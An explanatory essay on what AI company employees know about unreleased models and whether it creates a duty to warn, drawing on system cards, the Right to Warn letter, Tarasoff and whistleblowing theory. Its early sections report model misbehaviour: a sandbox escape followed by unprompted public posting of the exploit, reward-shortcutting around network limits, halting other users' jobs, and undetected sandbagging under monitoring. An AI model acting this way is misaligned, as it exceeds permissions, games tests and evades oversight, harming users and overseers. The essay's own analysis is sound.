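# Inside knowledge of unreleased AI systems and the duty to warn the public

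## What employees of AI companies know before the public does

AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind spend months training and testing a large AI model, and they often use it inside the company before customers can. During that time, their employees learn things about the model that outsiders cannot see. Inside knowledge is information about an AI company's systems or conduct that its staff have and the public does not. Since 2024, employees, lawmakers and researchers have argued over whether staff should be free to share it. Whether staff can be obliged to share it is a separate and less settled question. A duty to warn is an obligation to tell people of a danger they face, and knowing something alarming about an unreleased model might alone be enough to create one.

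Employees of AI companies differ in what they know about unreleased systems and when they learn it. An engineer who works on billing may know no more about the next model than a newspaper reader does.

### A model's life inside the company

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is probably the fullest public account of a model's history before release. A system card is the safety report a company publishes with a model. This one, dated 7 April, runs to more than 240 pages and contains an unusual amount about what staff saw and when.

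The people who train a model are the first to learn about it. They save and test copies of the unfinished model, and with Mythos Preview the early signs pointed to very strong general abilities. Researchers also monitor the model's behaviour during training. An automated tool summarised several hundred thousand transcripts, and several researchers reviewed the summaries. They found that the model occasionally got around network restrictions to download data that let it shortcut its task. It tried this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. A few people therefore had early hints of the model's strength and misbehaviour, but the company's researchers could not tell how such behaviour would carry over to real use.

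Capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, including dangerous things, involve both staff specialists and outside testers. The staff specialists often work with a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual safeguards, so they see abilities that an ordinary customer may never encounter. Outside testers can also get access, as when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several external groups, including government organisations. The results are seldom a clear yes or no. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, reports that biology experts rated from 0 to 4 how much the model helped them plan a catastrophic attack. The median score was 2, meaning the model gave specific, usable information that saves an expert meaningful time.

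Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, internal experts draft a periodic Risk Report and colleagues comment on it. The chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve the report before it goes to the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Employees with regular clearance get a version that may contain redactions, so they can know less than the experts who drafted it, and learn it later.

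The next stage is internal deployment, a company's use of a model for its own work, often before or instead of release. Until Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff could start using a new version as soon as the tests run during training looked good enough. This time, the company blocked the model for 24 hours from tools in which it could act on its own. A team drawn from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen checks in parallel, and research leaders reviewed a single recommendation before lifting the block. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. Internal use began on 24 February, giving many more people than the test team first-hand experience of the model.

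The worst behaviour appeared after that. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions, and admitted that it had not known the level of risk when it first deployed them. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a sealed-off computer and send a message to the researcher running the evaluation. The model succeeded, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email. Without being asked, the model then posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites, so some trace of the episode was on the open internet before the company published anything about it. The leaders who lifted the block in February knew less about the model's dangers than the people who read the monitoring reports some weeks later.

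OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, describes how the company introduces a model to its staff. The model must pass alignment tests before internal use, then goes through a period of restricted deployment before becoming more widely available to staff as a coding agent. OpenAI tightened its controls after agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

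Outsiders see almost none of what employees see. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that the public can learn about a released product whatever its maker chooses to publish, because users complain, researchers probe it and competitors take it apart. Information about a model used only inside the company gets out only when the company decides to disclose it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list what companies ought to report about such models, including how many employees have access and how senior they are. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from Apollo Research, argues in its summary that companies may have strong reasons never to release their most advanced systems.

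Most employees don't have inside knowledge of a given project either. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), relaying a Financial Times report, describes a system at OpenAI called "tenting", in which only people admitted to a project may see its code or data, or discuss it. OpenAI used tenting for o1, one of its major models. Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI's Culture of Secrets and Chaos* quotes a former OpenAI engineer, French-Owen, who recalled regularly reading company news in the press before OpenAI had announced it to staff.

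Much of this becomes public when a model is released. The Mythos Preview card came out six weeks after internal use began, when Anthropic gave a limited set of partners access to the model for defending software. A model of the same class for general use, Claude Fable 5, followed on 9 June, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). But publication is never complete. Anthropic's policy allows redactions for legal reasons, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. The company also withholds some test scenarios, because a published scenario could end up in the training data of a later model, which might then recognise the test. The policy also requires Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose risks, from sabotage or from automated research, well beyond those it has already analysed in public.

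### Five kinds of inside knowledge

Employees of AI companies learn five kinds of information before the public does: capability results, safety test results, incidents, training methods, and plans or company conduct. What an outsider could do with the information varies a good deal by kind.

Capability results are findings about what a model can do. Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance, and Anthropic gave this as the main reason for withholding general release. Anyone who runs a hospital network has an interest in knowing this, and some interest in knowing it early.

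Safety test results concern how a model behaves and whether the protections around it hold. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without detection. Unlike a capability result, which concerns what people might do with a model, this one concerns whether the company can keep control of it. Safety results also need more interpretation. OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break security restrictions overall, so an employee who knew only the monitoring result would have a truthful but rather misleading picture.

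A researcher asked an early Mythos Preview to stop one evaluation job, and it also stopped similar jobs belonging to every other user. On another occasion it put an internal user's work on a public web page against that user's wishes. Anthropic reported no harm to the public from either incident. But an employee who knows of such an incident doesn't have to argue that the behaviour could occur outside a laboratory test, because it already has.

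Training methods include the data, the algorithms, and the order in which engineers apply them. Companies guard these details closely, and disclosing them would usually help competitors a lot without making the public safer. But some training problems bear directly on safety. For example, Anthropic disclosed an incident, apparently in training, that could have affected how Mythos Preview and other recent models use their written reasoning, which staff read for signs of trouble.

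Employees can know what a company plans to do, whether it keeps its promises and how it treats people who object. Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, told a US Senate subcommittee that during his three years at OpenAI there were long periods when security holes would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He also said that OpenAI had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigorous testing. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, observe that a company can take a serious risk, and break its own safety policy, without breaking any law. They count whistleblower protection among the main tools for transparency, along with outside testing and published information.

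### The Right to Warn letter

The present debate began with OpenAI's exit agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at the company for two years on governance and safety, mainly as a forecaster, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign it. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI insiders who want to raise concerns, documents the case in *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. The agreement permanently barred departing staff from criticising the company or even mentioning that the agreement existed, which partly explains why the public had not heard of it. By refusing, Kokotajlo put at risk vested shares that he valued at about 85% of his family's net worth. The news site Vox reported on the agreements on 17 May, and the next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity.

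On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, Ramana Kumar, Neel Nanda, Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other six stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

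The open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" states that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can and cannot do, how adequate their protections are, and how likely various harms are. In the signatories' view, the companies had only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public. They argued that current and former employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking. They also thought whistleblower law gave them little help because it focuses on illegal acts, and many AI risks were not yet regulated.

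The claim about obligations is now somewhat out of date. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that also protects some employees who report risks, requires companies to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But Kwon and Casper note that these summaries are confidential, leave out the underlying test data, and are not independently checked.

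The signatories asked companies for four things:

1. to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and not to punish such criticism by withholding money an employee has already earned;
2. to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a qualified independent organisation;
3. to support open criticism, to the public as well, so long as staff protect trade secrets;
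4. not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

They conceded in their last request that employees should use a proper anonymous process first once one exists, and should remain free to go straight to the public only while none does. They also accepted an exception for trade secrets, which would cover most knowledge of training methods. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to an anonymous hotline it already ran.

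### From a right to a duty

All four requests bind only the company. A right to warn, in the letter's sense, is a freedom to speak without punishment, and a person who has it may keep quiet without doing anything wrong. Kokotajlo, for example, had risked a fortune to keep his freedom to criticise OpenAI, but wrote in May 2024 that he was not yet sure what he would want to say. Conversely, someone bound by a harsh contract might have a duty to warn but no protection for doing so.

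Still, the letter contains much of the material for a duty. If employees are among the few who can see a danger, it is natural to ask whether they may decline to mention it. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Other people face a serious danger.
2. The employee has good evidence of it.
3. Those people lack that evidence and cannot readily get it.
4. A warning would help.
5. The employee can bear the cost of giving it.

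So the employee ought to warn.

The conclusion follows only if anyone who meets all five conditions ought to warn, and that moral rule needs its own defence. An employee who helped cause the danger, or whose profession has a duty to report it, would have a separate reason to warn, regardless of what she knew.

Being an insider matters for premise (3), which concerns privileged knowledge. Knowledge is privileged when others who need it lack it and cannot readily obtain it. Without that condition, the argument would apply equally to anyone who had read a published system card. Premise (4) is separate because privileged knowledge is not always useful, and the same fact can satisfy the premise for one audience but not another. An ordinary computer user who heard in March 2026 that an unreleased model could break into web browsers could have done very little about it. The people who maintain the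 browsers could have done a lot, and Anthropic chose organisations that look after important software as its first outside partners.

Premise (2) is harder to meet than it looks. Anthropic's experts had every test result, yet they wrote that they could not say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 would significantly help a person with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. A single employee will often have less evidence.

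### An invented evaluator

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator at an AI company with 3,000 employees finds on 1 March that an unreleased model has a dangerous ability. Forty colleagues see the result. The company plans to release the model, with a system card, on 1 June.

She knows about the result because she has access to it. She and the 40 others who know make up about 1.4% of the staff, and the other 2,959 employees know no more about it than the public does. If the plan holds and the system card includes the result, everyone will be able to read about it 92 days after she found it.

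Her test is good evidence of what the model can do, but weaker evidence that anybody is in danger in March. No customer can use the model yet, so any danger before June would have to come from theft, misuse by staff or the model's own behaviour in internal use. She does not know whether the company will fix the problem before release, postpone the release, or publish the finding in terms too general for outsiders to understand. Any of her 40 colleagues could also give the same warning.

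## When knowing of a danger creates a duty to warn

On 11 June 1945, five weeks before the first atomic bomb test, seven scientists at the University of Chicago finished a secret report on how the bomb would affect world politics. They worked on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built it. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) described themselves as a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". They therefore felt a duty to urge the government to face the political problems the bomb would create. An AI employee who has seen an alarming test result may be tempted to conclude that they have a similar duty.

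The scientists based their duty on their knowledge, their role in creating the danger, and their expertise. They wrote that earlier scientists could disclaim direct responsibility for how other people used their discoveries, but that they could not, because their own success carried far greater dangers. They added that their familiarity with the science and their long thought about its consequences obliged them to offer advice. Because all three grounds supported the same duty, they had no reason to ask which one created it.

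Their knowledge was also less exclusive than the phrase about the rest of mankind suggests. The same report calls the fundamental facts of nuclear power "common knowledge" and notes that Russian scientists understood the basic implications in 1940. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971, recalls in The Nation's *Hiroshima Day* that his ninth-grade class in Michigan wrote essays about a uranium bomb in the autumn of 1944. Their teacher had come across a magazine article on the subject. The pupils, aged about 13, concluded that humanity could not safely control such a weapon. They could not know that the bomb would be ready within a year or that the government meant to drop it on a Japanese city without warning. The scientists' inside knowledge was that a danger many people could imagine had become real and close.

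### Whom the atomic scientists told

Franck's committee addressed its report only to the government. The copy in the US National Archives is number two of six, and its first page is marked SECRET and has a notice that the law forbids showing it to unauthorised people. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. An aide falsely told him that the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, was away, so Franck left it with an assistant. It is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw it. The Interim Committee, which handled atomic policy, had already concluded on 1 June that the United States should use the bomb without warning. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the committee reached the same conclusion at its meeting on 21 June.

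People with the same secret knowledge disagreed about what they should do with it. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, attached a cover sheet objecting that Franck's committee had ignored the lives the bomb would probably save. He also argued that unless the bomb was used in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what the next one would be like. Franck's committee did not think that a danger should always be made public either. They wrote that if international control looked unlikely, it might be better to postpone even a harmless demonstration, to delay an arms race.

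Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted most of the report, later compared the experience to being surrounded by a soundproof wall. In October 1945, when the public already knew about the bomb, he and a colleague, John Simpson, argued in *Life* magazine that scientists had a moral obligation to warn the public as well as policy makers. In a 1971 letter to the *New York Times*, which Ellsberg quotes, Rabinowitch wrote that he had lost sleep before Hiroshima over whether to tell the American people through a newspaper, and that he now felt he would have been right to do it. Ellsberg agrees, and adds that Rabinowitch would have faced prison. It is hard to know what a leak would have achieved. It might have started a public argument, or it might have alerted Japan and changed nothing in Washington.

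The public first saw the Franck Report in May 1946, with cuts. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, lists eight changes that officials required and finds no technical justification for some of them. Officials deleted a statement that the way the weapons were first revealed to the world might be of fateful importance. Another sentence, inked over in the archive copy, expressed the fear that using the bomb early and unannounced might lead other nations to see the United States as a new Germany. This is some reason to be wary when an organisation decides for itself which of its warnings outsiders may read.

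### Knowledge as ground and knowledge as trigger

The reasoning "we know, therefore we must speak" can express two claims. The ground claim is that knowing of a danger itself creates a duty to warn the people it threatens if they are unaware of it. The trigger claim is that the person already has some other duty, and that learning of the danger makes that duty call for a warning. The other duty might be to rescue people in peril, to do a job properly, or to avoid being complicit in a wrong.

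Which claim is right determines who has the duty. Suppose the hypothetical evaluator leaves a printout of her 1 March test result on a train, and a commuter finds it and understands it. He now has the same duty as she does if it comes from knowing of the danger, but he has none if it comes from her job or from having helped to build the model.

Without further conditions, the ground claim is false. Someone who knows that a bridge has collapsed ought to tell a driver heading towards it, but need not tell a driver going the other way, who does not need the warning. A defender of the claim can add that the other person must need the warning, lack the information and be able to use it, which brings back most of the five premises already set out for an employee's duty. But the duty then looks like the ordinary duty to help people in danger, and knowledge matters because it puts someone in a position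 to help.

Even so, the ground claim is partly right. If everybody has a duty to rescue, then knowledge determines which of the people who might have stopped the driver must act. I think people usually mean this when they say that knowledge obliges. On this view, knowledge triggers a duty that anyone can have.

### A therapist, the police and the same threat

The best-known legal case on the duty to warn is the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at the university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but Moore could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore and two psychiatrists decided that Poddar should go to a mental hospital for observation, and Moore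 wrote to the campus police asking for help. The officers took Poddar into custody, found him rational and released him when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then ordered staff to destroy Moore's letter and notes and to take no further steps to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her on 27 October.

These are the parents' allegations, and the court decided only that they could support a lawsuit. Once a therapist determines that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone, or should have determined it by the standards of the profession, he must use reasonable care to protect that person. This may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. He may break confidentiality only as far as necessary to avert the danger.

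Moore had also alerted the campus police, but the court found that the officers had no duty to warn Tarasoff because they had no special relationship with her or with Poddar. This fits the trigger claim, since the therapists' relationship with their patient grounded their duty to her, and what they learned from him triggered it. The relationship also made them answerable for a danger they should have recognised but missed, which a duty based on knowledge alone could not do.

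The case does not refute the claim that knowing of a danger can by itself create a duty to warn. The judges expressly declined to decide whether foreseeing the harm would have been enough, because the relationship settled the matter. They also wrote that legal duties are not "discoverable facts of nature" but conclusions about when people should be liable.

The therapists' duty rested on their relationship with Poddar, the source of the danger. The parents did not claim that the therapists had any relationship with their daughter. An AI evaluator is in a similar position, because her job is to examine the model and she doesn't know the people it might hurt. However, she has less control over the model than a therapist has over treatment, and someone senior may overrule her. Moore argued that he had to obey his superior, Powelson, and the Supreme Court of California left that question open.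 On the separate claim that Moore should have had Poddar confined, the court said that holding a subordinate liable for failing to prevail over his superior would impose "a rather onerous duty".

A footnote in the opinion contains a rule that may suit AI companies better. Someone who realises that their earlier act has created an unreasonable risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent the harm. The judges found no facts that would make this rule apply to the police. It seems more likely to apply to a company that has trained a dangerous model. It might also apply to an engineer who helped give the model the dangerous ability, but an evaluator who merely discovered that ability created little or no risk by doing so.

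Two justices wrote separately about how unreliable such predictions are. Justice Mosk agreed with the result only because the therapists had actually predicted the killing. He would have removed the words "should have" from the court's rule because psychiatrists predict violence so badly. Justice Clark, who would have dismissed the case, cited 989 people whom psychiatrists had judged too dangerous for ordinary mental hospitals. After a court decision moved them to such hospitals anyway, only seven (0.7%) did anything within a year that was dangerous enough to send them back. Clark also argued that a duty to warn would cause more violence than it prevented, because patients who fear disclosure will avoid treatment or hold back in therapy.

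The majority replied that a warning does a patient much less harm than locking him up, and so needs less certainty. It considered some needless warnings acceptable for the sake of the lives that other warnings might save. The first point applies well to AI. A warning needs more proof the more damage it would do if wrong, and a mistaken note to a safety team does much less damage than a mistaken public alarm.

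### Strangers and the duty to rescue

Outside special relationships, the common law imposes no general duty to rescue or warn strangers. A strong swimmer may legally watch a stranger drown. The Supreme Court of California called this rule "morally questionable" and attributed its survival to practical difficulties, such as setting a standard of unselfishness or finding a workable rule for cases where fifty people might all have helped. These are reasons for courts not to enforce a duty to rescue, but they don't show that the swimmer did nothing wrong, so the absence of a legal duty is weak evidence about what someone who knows of a danger morally owes to strangers.

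The philosopher Peter Singer argued in his 1972 essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. For example, a person who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning should wade in, even though his clothes will get muddy. In his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, T. M. Scanlon defended a less demanding principle, that it is wrong not to prevent something very bad when doing so would take only a slight or even moderate sacrifice. He also argued that if someone realizes during a conversation that he knows something that would save the other person a great deal of effort in her life's main project, it would be wrong to keep it from her out of indifference. If so, withholding a fact that could save her life must be worse.

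Under either principle, the commuter with the printout may have a duty to warn, even though he has no role at the company and did nothing to create the danger. These principles are therefore the best support for the idea that knowing of a danger can oblige someone who has no other connection to it.

The passer-by at the pond can see the child and knows what wading in will do, but the evaluator is much less certain about both the danger and the effect of a warning. Suppose there is one chance in 100 that the model's ability will kill someone before 1 June, and one chance in 10 that a public warning in March would prevent it. The warning then has one chance in 1,000 of helping. That is a poor reason to ruin a career if one life is at stake, but if 10,000 lives are at stake, the warning saves ten on average, and Singer's principle would seem to require it. The evaluator does not know any of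 these numbers, however, and she would also have to subtract whatever harm the warning did.

Singer and Scanlon also disagree about how much the evaluator must sacrifice. The fortune that Daniel Kokotajlo risked over OpenAI's exit agreement was more than a moderate sacrifice, so Scanlon's principle would not require it, but Singer's could if enough lives depended on it. Many philosophers find Singer's principle too demanding, and Scanlon's limit seems closer to what people can reasonably ask of one another. But the sacrifice depends on the kind of warning. The evaluator would give up almost nothing by telling a safety team, so even a modest duty of rescue could require that without requiring her to go to a newspaper.

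### Why obvious dangers need no warning

In American product law, the duty to warn depends on the supplier knowing more about a danger than the user does. Section 388 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential 1965 summary of the common law, covers anyone who supplies a thing for others to use. As quoted in an opinion on the Illinois Courts website, it holds suppliers liable for physical harm if they know or have reason to know that the thing is dangerous in its intended use, have no reason to believe that users will realise this, and fail to use reasonable care to inform them.

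The middle condition excuses suppliers from warning about obvious dangers. LexPlug's summary of *Mele v. Turner* gives an example. An 18-year-old college student sued the people who had let him use a lawn mower, and lost because the danger of a spinning blade is obvious and he admitted that he had known about it.

Courts have extended the idea to expert buyers. In an opinion published by Justia, a federal appeals court upheld a judgment for the company Celanese under the "sophisticated user" defence, which rests on section 388. Roughly, a supplier may not have to warn the people who handle a product if it can reasonably rely on a knowledgeable buyer to protect them. Similarly, someone who finds a flaw in a web browser can warn its engineers instead of its users.

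Section 388 requires more than unequal knowledge. The duty falls on the supplier because the supplier put the dangerous thing into someone's hands. A stranger who knows that the mower is faulty has no duty under this rule. So in product law, as in the Tarasoff case, unequal knowledge is necessary for a duty to warn but does not create it.

Under this rule, the evaluator would have no legal duty in March, because her company has not yet supplied the model to customers. If it does so on 1 June, the duty will be the company's. The section covers "chattels", an old legal word for movable things, and courts might not count an AI model as one. The moral idea behind the rule is still useful because it focuses on what the endangered people will actually realise, which may be less than what they could look up. For example, a finding on page 180 of a system card is available to everyone, but most of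 the people it concerns will never read it.

### Information that somebody paid for

Contract law, by contrast, often lets people profit from knowing more than the other side. In *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), a merchant had bought a large quantity of tobacco after hearing, before the sellers did, that the war with Britain was over. The news raised the price. The U.S. Supreme Court said that a buyer need not tell a seller about outside events that may affect the price, but must not mislead the seller.

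Kronman (1978), in *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts*, defended this freedom to stay silent on economic grounds. He distinguished information that people acquire deliberately, by spending time or money, from information they come across by chance. A firm will stop surveying land for minerals if it must tell the owner what it found before buying. The law should therefore let it keep quiet, because society benefits from the search. People need no such reward for information they acquire casually, so the law can require them to disclose it without losing much. Kronman thought this applied to a seller who knows that a house has termites, because owners learn of termites by living there and would still do so if they had to tell buyers. *Exposure to the unexpected*, an economic model of contracts, similarly finds that compulsory disclosure is always best for information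 that simply reaches someone, but is best for information that someone chose to gather only under strong conditions.

AI companies acquire nearly all their inside knowledge deliberately, by spending heavily on training methods and testing. If Kronman's argument covered dangers to third parties, a company could keep an alarming test result private, much as a mining firm can with its survey.

Kronman's argument does not seem to justify keeping an AI model's dangers secret. He was writing about bargains, in which the party who knows less gets a worse price. A person whom a dangerous model might hurt is not bargaining, and may die. More importantly, the mining firm needs secrecy to earn back the cost of its survey, since it profits only by buying the land cheaply. An AI company can recover the cost of a safety test in other ways, because the test helps it build a product to sell. Training methods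 are different because competitors could copy them, so Kronman's argument gives good support to the trade-secret exception that the Right to Warn signatories accepted.

If finding a danger creates a duty to disclose it, a company has a reason not to look. Justice Clark had a similar worry about therapy, that patients would reveal less if therapists had to disclose what they heard. The Supreme Court of California answered that such predictions were speculative, and noted that an earlier decision requiring some therapists to disclose what patients had said did not seem to have damaged psychotherapy in the state. That answer is less reassuring about companies, which can choose deliberately what to test. A law requiring the tests would remove the incentive to avoid them, but a private moral duty on employees would not, and might even strengthen it. This is a real objection to saying that employees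 must always go public, though a much weaker one to a duty to tell a regulator in confidence.

Even where Kronman's argument works, it protects the company's investment. The evaluator was paid a salary to run the test and has no investment of her own to recover. She owes the company confidentiality because she agreed to it, and a serious enough danger can override such a promise, as it did for the therapists.

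### Three accounts of whistleblowing

In his 1982 textbook *Business Ethics*, Richard De George treated whistleblowing as a breach of loyalty that needs a justification. He argued that an employee may go public when the company will do serious and considerable harm to the public, she has reported the threat to her immediate superior, and, if that failed, she has exhausted the other routes inside the company, normally up to the board. She must go public only if she also has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change.

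By De George's criteria, the invented evaluator is not yet permitted to warn the public on 1 March, let alone obliged to. She has a dangerous result, but no sign that the company will mishandle it, and she has hardly begun to use the internal routes. If getting an answer from the board took 60 days, only 32 of her 92 days would remain before the planned release. Her records would also fall short of the proof De George requires, because they show that the system has a dangerous ability but not that harm is likely.

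Michael Davis objected, in his 1996 article *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, that conditions like De George's do not fit the people we admire as whistleblowers. They usually suffer greatly for speaking out, which is odd if the duty is just to help when doing so takes little sacrifice. They often fail to change anything. Sometimes there is no longer any harm to prevent, as when Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the booster rockets for the space shuttle *Challenger*, testified to the official inquiry after the shuttle had exploded.

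Davis instead based the duty on complicity. On his theory, an employee must reveal what she knows to the public, or to a suitable representative of it, when she learned it through her work for an organisation she joined voluntarily, she believes the organisation is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing, and she believes her work will contribute to the wrong unless she speaks. These beliefs must be justified and true, but she does not have to be able to prove them to anyone else or expect her disclosure to succeed.

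De George and Davis would disagree about an evaluator whose manager deletes the test records and whose company tells customers that the model has no dangerous abilities. She knows what she saw but cannot prove it. De George would say that she may speak once she has tried the internal routes, but need not. On Davis's theory she must, provided that her own work has helped to make the company's assurance believable. Davis seems right that a guilty company should not be able to cancel her duty by destroying the evidence. But De George's demand for proof also protects people, since a public accusation without documents can ruin her and mislead everyone else. His stricter standard therefore makes sense for going to a newspaper. Davis's looser one makes sense for going to a regulator who can demand the company's records and so does not need her to bring them.

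Davis's theory also does not easily fit Boisjoly's case, which it should explain. He had argued against the launch the night before, so it is hard to call him complicit in it. On the evaluator's original facts, the theory gives her no duty to speak. Finding a dangerous ability in a model is not wrongdoing, and neither is planning to publish the finding in a system card on 1 June. That would change if the company decided to leave the result out, or ignored an obvious risk that somebody would steal the model before then.

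Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola defend a third view in their 2019 book *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* They think De George and others make whistleblowing look like a heroic last resort when it should be an ordinary part of working in an organisation. Each role in an organisation comes with powers for certain purposes. When someone uses those powers in a way those purposes cannot justify, the organisation's members can no longer properly answer to one another for what they do. Those who know about the misuse have a duty to report it, even if nobody outside the organisation has been harmed. The organisation should provide safe ways of reporting.

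This duty would require the evaluator to report at once if a colleague altered her result before it reached the people who approve the company's risk report, without waiting to see whether the model hurt anyone. But she owes the duty first to the organisation, and it concerns abuse of a role, so it gives her little reason to tell the public that a model is dangerous when all her colleagues are doing their jobs honestly. Ceva and Bocchiola's account is strongest for knowledge of company conduct, such as what William Saunders described in his testimony about OpenAI, while De George's fits knowledge of a dangerous product.

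De George bases the duty to warn on preventing harm, Davis on complicity, and Ceva and Bocchiola on a person's role. None of them bases it on knowledge itself. Without wrongdoing, only a duty to prevent harm could require the evaluator to warn outsiders in March, and that duty depends on more than her test result. It depends on whether outsiders already know, or could easily find out, what the model can do, and whether her evidence, or her opinion about what it means, is good enough to act on. It may also depend on whether 40 colleagues could give the same warning, and on how much a warning would harm her and other people if she chose its content and audience with care.

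## Measuring how far ahead of the public an insider is on capabilities

The hypothetical evaluator learns what her company's model can do 92 days before the public is due to, and this gap is her lead time. Her result is inside knowledge only until the system card comes out, so her lead time limits how long the result could oblige her to warn anyone. It also limits how much good a warning could do, because people need time to believe it and more time to act on it. Published dates show how long some real lead times were, and one researcher has guessed what an insider's whole advantage is worth.

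### The 2.5-month estimate

*How useful is the information you get*, a May 2026 post by Buck and Anders on the blog of the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, estimates the information advantage of working inside an AI company. Buck, who drafted the post, compares seeing everything he would know n months from now with taking a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic and seeing the private information its staff normally see. Counting only information that helps make AI go well, he guesses that the two would be equally useful to him if n were 2.5 months.

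The number is small mainly because he thinks companies have few secrets that bear on safety. Employees know much more than he does about how their company trains its models to behave and how colleagues react to bad news, and he considers this their biggest advantage. He thinks they are only slightly ahead on what models can do, because competition pushes companies to release a model soon after training and testing it. Insiders also misjudge models. ChatGPT's success surprised even people who had worked on it, and DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, turned out much better than most people, including employees of American companies, seem to have expected.

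An employee also sees only part of one company from the inside. Buck guesses that being a technical employee closes more than half of the knowledge gap between an outside researcher like him and the company's chief executive. Employees hear about competitors through rumours, much as Buck does.

He is an unusually well-informed outsider, though. He talks to company researchers all the time, and some tell him things that look like leaks. Someone who follows AI in the newspapers starts further behind, so the same job would probably give them more than 2.5 months of foresight. Company staff he asked gave a median estimate close to his own, but he doesn't say how many there were, and he would like someone to do a proper survey. Readers of Buck and Anders also raised objections. One wrote that people inside the companies work on an idea years before anyone knows whether it will succeed, which would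 make the advantage longer. Another suggested that employees may ignore good outside research because they are sure their own company has the answer, which would make it shorter.

The estimate has a more basic limit when applied to a duty to warn. It measures the combined value of all the information that comes with a job, so it doesn't show how long any single fact stays secret. An employee might learn of one dangerous ability a year early and of a thousand small matters a week early, and n could still come out at 2.5. The evaluator has one fact, and actual release dates are better evidence of how long it will stay secret.

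### Whether training secrets matter

Buck and Anders rank algorithms and model designs as the least important kind of inside knowledge. They argue that the leading companies can't have much secret know-how, because companies that publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind despite having less computing power and worse data. They also argue that a valuable secret could reveal little about danger. In their view, none of the publicly known changes in model design since GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, matters for understanding whether a model will do what people want.

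They allow three exceptions. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how best to divide a training budget between a bigger model and more data, before DeepMind published them. Outsiders could have used these laws to predict progress. OpenAI's staff also learned well before others that simply doing more reinforcement learning (training by reward) on long tasks would not bring massive gains. This was reassuring, since some alarming forecasts relied on such gains. Finally, OpenAI was secretive at first about using reinforcement learning on models that write out their reasoning. That method made models much stronger, and the written reasoning now helps staff monitor them. Outsiders now know most of what matters about all three.

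The argument from open-weight models is weaker than it looks, because their developers probably rely heavily on distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. As Buck and Anders concede in a footnote, a developer can copy abilities this way while remaining well behind on methods. One reader had the impression that companies have kept many trade secrets from outside researchers, and could not see how this fit with the small gap in abilities. Distillation may explain it. The second reason still holds, because a company could have many secrets but few that bear on danger.

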